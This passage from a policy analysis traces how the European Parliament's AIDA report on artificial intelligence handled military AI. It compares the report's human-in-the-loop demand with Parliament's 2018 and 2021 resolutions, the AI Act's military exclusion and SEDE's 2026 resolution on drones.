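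The dispute about the loop predated AIDA. Parltrack's *5 Amendments of Marco ZANNI related to 2020/2012(INL)* records that in 2020 Zanni, an Italian member of the far-right Identity and Democracy group, proposed adding the human-on-the-loop principle to an AFET opinion on AI ethics. Members who dealt with military AI would therefore have known what the choice between the two expressions meant.

The plenary could still amend the report further. European Parliament voting records on HowTheyVote.eu include separate roll calls on amendments, but the final tally does not show whether any of them concerned weapons.

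In the debate on 3 May, Voss again used the image of "digital colonies", which his colleagues had removed from his text. Science|Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022) quotes him warning that a Europe without leadership would accept that status. His explanatory statement at the back of the report had changed little and still contains the sentence "to be a global power means to be a leader in AI". The rapporteur writes this statement alone and members do not vote on it, so it reflects Voss's views more than Parliament's.

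### Did the invasion of Ukraine matter?

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, while members were still negotiating the report. Two weeks earlier, they had technically completed only the first chapter and some points of the second, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, last sticking points of Axel Voss’ report*. They therefore still had time to respond to the war in the recommendations on military AI before the committee voted on 22 March.

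The military paragraphs show no sign of a response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. None of them mentions either country. Less than a month after Russian troops crossed the border, the committee approved a text that no longer named Russia as a developer of autonomous weapons. Members may have agreed on this wording before the invasion and been reluctant to reopen it, which would also fit the outdated reference to the "future" Strategic Compass. Speeches and statements, such as Tudorache's, did mention the war, but they had no visible effect on the text.

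### The exemption for military AI

Voss's one military recommendation in the official draft was to exempt military AI from civilian AI law. He feared that too many rules would put the EU at a disadvantage to adversaries "that do not have such constraints". In paragraph 288 of the tabled text, the reference to adversaries is gone, and Parliament says only that military and national security uses should be "strictly distinct" from civilian ones. Both supporters of the exemption and people who want separate, stricter rules for armies can accept that wording.

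The real decision came in the negotiations on the AI Act, where several AIDA members played important roles. Tudorache and Brando Benifei led the work, and Voss wrote the legal affairs committee's opinion (European Parliament, 2023). According to Bertuzzi, parliamentary officials warned against exaggerating the link between the AIDA report and the AI Act, and one of Voss's colleagues accused him of trying to connect them.

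Members also disagreed about the military exclusion that the Commission had proposed in 2021. Parltrack, a website that collects parliamentary records, has an industry committee amendment dated 31 March 2022 that would apparently have brought military systems into the law by changing "excluded from" to "included in". It also has a transport committee amendment, dated the day after the plenary vote on AIDA's report, that would have extended the exclusion to systems "specially designed" or "modified" exclusively for military purposes.

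Article 2(3) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private company uses them. Voss got the exclusion he wanted, but the recitals justify it on different grounds, citing the member states' responsibility for national security and describing international law as the more suitable framework for lethal force. The Commission had proposed the exclusion six months before Voss's draft, so he was defending an existing plan.

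When police use software to recognise faces in a crowd, the Act imposes requirements such as human oversight and record-keeping. The Act does not apply when an army uses the same software exclusively to find targets, although a mistake could be deadlier. A system that later moves from military to civilian use must comply.

Some of the criticism comes from people close to the armed forces. Torregrosa Basco (2026) describes the situation as an "EU Regulation Gap" in *Emerging Technologies and the Laws of War*, a study for Finabel, an organisation of European land force commanders. The term is a fair description of EU law, but armies are still bound by the laws of war, and most EU countries have a treaty duty to review new weapons before using them.

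The best defence of the exclusion is that the AI Act is mainly a product safety law. Its procedures are designed to keep products from harming people, whereas a weapon that works properly often harms them. This explains why the Act is the wrong law for weapons, but it does not show that the EU needs no other law for them. National weapons reviews are usually secret, so outsiders cannot easily check whether they replace the oversight that civilian systems receive.

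A change seems unlikely soon. Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted* describes a revision of the Act that two parliamentary committees approved on 18 March 2026, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions. The revision's main changes were delays to the rules on high-risk systems and a ban on "nudification" tools. Neither concerns armies, and the delays suggest that Voss's worry about overregulation had become more widely shared.

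### Arms race or empty restraint?

The problem with Voss's argument about unconstrained adversaries is that Moscow and Beijing could make it too. If every government frees its armed forces from rules because its rivals have none, nobody will ever accept rules. Speed makes this worse, because a country whose enemy can attack within seconds has a strong reason to let software respond, and its enemy then has the same reason. The result could be the automated escalation that Parliament fears in paragraph 51. The competition argument also depends on good evidence about what rivals are doing, and the report has almost none on military AI.

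On the other hand, a country that renounces a technology it does not have gives its rivals little reason to do the same. Arms control usually involves an exchange, and a state without relevant weapons or expertise has less to offer and may struggle to detect cheating. Soldiers who face autonomous drones also need defences against them, even if their parliament has called for a ban. This became a practical concern for the EU's eastern members after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

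These arguments are largely compatible. A European army can invest in AI for logistics, surveillance and drone defence while keeping a human in charge of attacks on people, which is roughly the position Parliament reached. The arguments conflict over weapons for which human approval takes too long. Voss's "on the loop" was a possible compromise on these weapons, but the committee rejected it and did not adopt another.

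Experience with landmines supports both sides. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines greatly reduced their use and trade even though the United States, Russia and China never joined, so restraint can achieve a lot without the great powers. But by early 2026 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all EU members near Russia, had left the treaty because they no longer felt safe without the mines.

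## How did the report relate to the positions of AFET and SEDE?

Parliament had called for a ban on autonomous weapons twice before AIDA existed. It did so again, with help from its Committee on Foreign Affairs (AFET), about four months into AIDA's work. The AIDA report therefore mostly repeated existing policy on weapons. Its main addition was the strict demand for a human in the loop.

### The 2018 resolution

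According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018), Parliament first called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons that can strike without human intervention in February 2014, in a resolution on armed drones that 534 members supported. On 12 September 2018, Parliament adopted a resolution devoted entirely to the subject by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. Its main demands, quoted in Conn's *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots* (2018), were that EU governments adopt a common position that ensures meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons, "including during deployment", and work towards negotiations on a binding treaty.

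The words about deployment conflicted with the view of the Dutch government at the time, which, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, was that good programming before deployment gave people enough control. On that view, engineers who restrict a drone to one valley and one type of vehicle have controlled it, even if nobody watches the flight. Governments also disagreed about a treaty. Austria wanted to start negotiations, while France and Germany proposed a non-binding declaration. These disagreements help explain why AIDA had to ask for a common position again in 2022.

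The 2018 resolution defines autonomous weapons more clearly than the AIDA report does. The official summary, the European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), describes them as weapons without meaningful human control over "selecting and attacking individual targets", so a ban on them would not cover weapons under such control. Parliament also stated that EU forces operated no autonomous weapons, so members presumably did not count the automatic guns on European ships. The AIDA text leaves the status of those guns unclear.

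The political groups disagreed more than the large majority suggests. The Greens/EFA's *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* (2018) presents the resolution as the Greens' initiative. A week before the vote, the EPP had proposed a different text, *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (Gahler, Preda and colleagues, 2018), which asked for a common position but not a ban. It would have called a weapon autonomous only if its designers meant it to change its own logic, disregard its original task and rewrite its rules of engagement, a definition that fits hardly any real weapon. It treated human control as meaningful if an operator could change the weapon's task or "terminate an engagement". It also excluded defences against missiles, munitions and aircraft, and warned that "self-imposed restrictions" could make Europe lose its technological edge.

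Voss took much the same position on operators, defensive weapons and rivals in 2021, so his draft reflected the EPP's established view of defence more than anything AIDA had found. The EPP joined five other groups in tabling the final resolution in 2018, and it backed the AIDA report in 2022. Both times, it accepted a stricter text than it had proposed.

### The disputed resolution of January 2021

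On 20 January 2021, Parliament adopted a resolution on AI and international law by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. Fifty-three per cent of those taking part voted in favour, compared with 82 per cent in 2018. The legal affairs committee was in charge, and its rapporteur was Gilles Lebreton, a French member of the far-right Identity and Democracy group. The European Parliament's *Rapport sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2021) lists AFET as an associated committee, a status for committees with a strong claim to part of a subject. Urmas Paet, an Estonian liberal, wrote AFET's opinion.

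The resolution also deals with courts, health care and facial recognition. On weapons, Parliament called for an EU-wide strategy and a ban on "killer robots". But a summary reproduced by Parltrack adds that lethal autonomous weapons should be "used as a last resort" and are lawful only under strict human control, so the ban can cover only those without it. That condition is hard to reconcile with the 2018 definition, under which a weapon with meaningful human control is not a lethal autonomous weapon.

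That ambiguity is probably what worried the Socialists and Democrats (S&D). In a statement on the day of the vote, the group accused the far right, with conservative support, of using the report to "muddy the waters" around the complete ban. It did not say which sentences it objected to, but it most likely meant the conditions for lawful use. The group also wanted a moratorium on facial recognition by public authorities, so its opposition does not reflect its views on weapons alone. The defence press was also divided. Tigner's *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI* described the resolution as Parliament's "definitive position", while the headline of B2's *Artificial intelligence* asked whether members had crossed the red line on killer robots.

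The conditions may come partly from AFET. Paet's draft opinion focused on how armies may use AI. It invoked the Martens Clause, an old rule that the principles of humanity and the public conscience protect people in war even where no treaty does. It also listed "a minimum set of requirements" for military AI, beginning with the ability to tell combatants from non-combatants. The summary of the adopted resolution uses the same phrase about lethal autonomous weapons.

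Members proposed 67 amendments to Paet's draft, according to Parltrack. One would have recalled that Parliament had already called for a ban twice, and another would have asked Russia and the United States to stop developing the weapons. Amendment 22 would have added that no AI system should "be permitted to automatically decide to end a human life". Parltrack's *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2020/2013(INI)* lists that amendment, so Tudorache, AIDA's chair, had argued for human decisions on lethal force more than a year before his committee did.

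In January 2021, the European Parliament described human control as having the means to "correct, halt or disable" a system at all times. An operator on the loop meets this description, so Voss's version was closer to Parliament's existing policy than the rule that replaced his.

### The joint hearing of March 2021

Six weeks after that vote, AIDA held a hearing in two parts. The session with AFET on 1 March covered diplomacy and regulation, and the session with the Subcommittee on Security and Defence (SEDE) on 4 March covered cybersecurity and defence. The European Parliament's minutes, *Audition commune sur la dimension politique extérieure de l’IA* (2021), show that Voss and Paet both made closing remarks on the second day. Fifteen members also spoke, none of them from The Left.

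Two of the six experts who spoke on 4 March concentrated on rivalry and alliances. Geoană (2021), NATO's deputy secretary general, said in *Opening remarks* that Russia and China were adopting AI quickly, "with little regard for human rights and data privacy", and that NATO had to move faster to keep its edge. He called for a common framework for responsible use, based on democratic values, but did not discuss a ban on autonomous weapons. Gilman Louie, of the US National Security Commission on AI, proposed a high-level transatlantic dialogue on new technologies. His commission also wanted a coalition of democracies, according to the European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on ‘The External Policy Dimensions of AI’* (2021).

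François Arbault, who was responsible for the defence industry at the Commission, told AIDA's members that the coming AI Act would not cover military uses because its legal basis did not allow it. They therefore knew about the exclusion before the Commission published its proposal in April. Arbault also said that the European Defence Fund would support AI, but that projects had to comply with international law and its ethical principles.

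The other three experts discussed human control. Pieter Elands, of the Dutch research institute TNO, argued that autonomous systems stay controllable if people set their goals and limits. His framework involves detailed explanations before, during and after a mission. He also warned that states must agree on what "meaningful human control" means before they can fully prohibit weapons that lack it. This is a fair criticism of paragraph 292, but it does not rule out a treaty. Diplomats can define the term during negotiations and begin with clear cases, such as a weapon that nobody can recall.

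Anja Dahlmann, of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, offered a minimum definition under which an operator needs to understand the situation and have options to intervene. That would rule out hurried approvals in which the operator can refuse but may not understand what is on the screen, although these pass Parliament's in-the-loop test. She preferred a "Treaty Plus", a mix of binding rules and more adaptable soft law, and suggested that an EU common position could settle the definition.

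In *What Europe can do towards regulating autonomous weapons*, Minor (2021), representing the disarmament group Article 36, wanted states to prohibit weapons that people cannot control and autonomous weapons that target people. States would have a positive duty to keep control of all other autonomous weapons. She reasoned that a list of forbidden devices would not be enough because autonomy depends on how a system is set up. She thought a treaty would be worthwhile even if some countries stayed out, because it would set standards that could influence them later.

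Several of these ideas reappear in the AIDA texts:

- Dahlmann's "Treaty Plus" resembles the combination of soft law and a binding treaty in Voss's unabridged draft for the European Parliament.
- The agreement demanded in paragraph 292 has the two parts that Minor described, a prohibition and a duty to keep humans in control.
- Louie's proposals resemble the technology alliance and the transatlantic working group in paragraphs 265 and 266.
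- Arbault's legal point became Voss's political demand that civilian AI law should not apply to armies.

Most of these ideas were already in circulation, so the similarities do not prove that the speakers were the source. The case for influence is strongest for Dahlmann, because her combination of ideas is fairly specific and Voss attended the session. However, the recommendations did not include Dahlmann's definition or Minor's proposed ban on weapons that target people. The European Parliament's paper on the hearing cited both the 2018 and 2021 resolutions, so it is very unlikely that Voss left the 2021 resolution out of his draft because AIDA was unaware of it.

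### Who was supposed to follow up?

In paragraph 164 of the November 2021 draft, the European Parliament would have asked AFET and SEDE by name to develop responses. The tabled text, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022), refers only to "relevant committees" (paragraph 297). This wording could include the industry and budget committees, which also deal with defence spending, but it no longer gave the two bodies with the most expertise a clear task.

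Some members belonged to more than one of the committees. Sven Mikser was a full member of AIDA and spoke for AFET at the hearing. The attendance list shows Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, as a substitute on both committees. Tudorache's amendments suggest that he also sat on AFET. These members could share ideas between the committees without a formal request.

SEDE could not have answered AIDA with a report of its own in 2022, because it was still a subcommittee and subcommittees work through their parent committee. Parliament voted in December 2024 to make SEDE a full committee, and the change took effect in early 2025.

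### From controlling weapons to building drones

AFET remained in charge of Parliament's annual report on security and defence policy for 2022, the first after the AIDA resolution. Parltrack's *37 Amendments of Juozas OLEKAS related to 2022/2050(INI)* shows the changes sought by Olekas, a Lithuanian Social Democrat. His version of the draft called on the EU and NATO to maintain "global technological leadership in military capabilities" and asked for more money for the European Defence Fund. AIDA's members had toned down such language seven months earlier. Since then, Russia's war had made the case for military strength more urgent than Voss's economic argument had been.

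SEDE's resolution on drones, which Parliament adopted on 22 January 2026, is the closest recent counterpart to AIDA's military paragraphs. The ECR Group's *SEDE backs ECR-led report on drones and modern warfare* quotes the rapporteur, Reinis Pozņaks, as saying that Europe could no longer rely on structures "designed for a bygone era". The European Parliament's *Drones and new systems of warfare* (2026) states that drones have caused more casualties in Ukraine than any other weapon. It says that armies across the EU and NATO should have combat drone units, both anti-tank and anti-personnel (paragraph 62).

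They also want Europe's defence industry to adopt "swarm autonomy" (paragraph 81) and the European Defence Fund to pay for research on "AI autonomy" (paragraph 120). Neither expression necessarily means that a drone chooses whom to kill. A swarm can use autonomy to keep its formation, and a single drone can use it to find its way when the enemy jams its signals. But the same software could help a drone continue an attack after it has lost contact with its operator, when it is difficult to keep a human in the loop. The recommendation of strike teams "with autonomous decision cycles" (paragraph 57) probably refers to the autonomy of soldiers, since it follows praise for Ukraine's decentralised drone units.

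In the resolution, Parliament also insists that military drones comply with international law and asks the Commission for a binding EU framework on military drone operations, with clearer rules of engagement and "ethical safeguards" (paragraph 91). That is a more ambitious request to the Commission than anything in AIDA's seven paragraphs on military use. It may also be harder to fulfil, because the treaties give the EU little power over national armies.

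The table compares the main texts.

| Text | Limits on weapons | Human control | Defence research | View of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 resolution | Ban on weapons without meaningful human control | Over selecting and attacking targets, including during deployment | Support for keeping such weapons out of EU programmes | An "unknown number of countries" developing such weapons |
| January 2021 resolution | Ban on "killer robots"; strict conditions for lawful use | A person can correct, halt or disable the system | Safe and technically rigorous development | Global rules needed; the EU should lead |
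| AIDA, 2022 | Ban on fully autonomous weapons | A human in the loop | More military AI research, with an exclusion for some weapons | China and the United States ahead in AI |
| SEDE's drones resolution, 2026 | Compliance with international law; a binding framework for drone operations | Ethical safeguards and clearer rules of engagement | EU money for "AI autonomy" | Russia and China ahead in drones, with new versions every three to six months |

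The emphasis on building up military strength extends beyond the right. In March 2026, Parliament adopted another SEDE resolution by 448 votes to 122, with 38 abstentions. Its rapporteur was Lucia Annunziata of the Socialists and Democrats. Eunews (2026) reports that the resolution lists AI among Europe's serious defence gaps, along with air defence, ammunition and drones. Annunziata said that the world was moving towards a kind of warfare "for which Europe is not equipped". A member can hold this view and still support a ban, as many did in 2022, but the order of priorities has changed.

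AIDA followed Parliament's earlier resolutions on the ban and the common position, but it set a stricter standard of human control than the 2021 resolution. It also anticipated SEDE's interest in military AI research, though there is little sign that SEDE followed AIDA. The drones resolution opens with a list of almost fifty references, including the EU's chemicals regulation and a technical rule on railway wagons, but not the AIDA resolution or those of 2018 and 2021. SEDE's members evidently did not think of the earlier positions as the starting point for a text on drone warfare. Such lists are often haphazard, however, so the omission does not show that SEDE rejected those positions.

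The list does include a 2025 Commission proposal for a European Competitiveness Fund, which would repeal the regulation behind the European Defence Fund. Article 10(6) of that regulation excludes certain autonomous weapons from funding, and this exclusion would disappear unless the new law contains a similar rule. Parliament would vote on the new law, so it could insist on keeping the exclusion or on the broader version it originally wanted.
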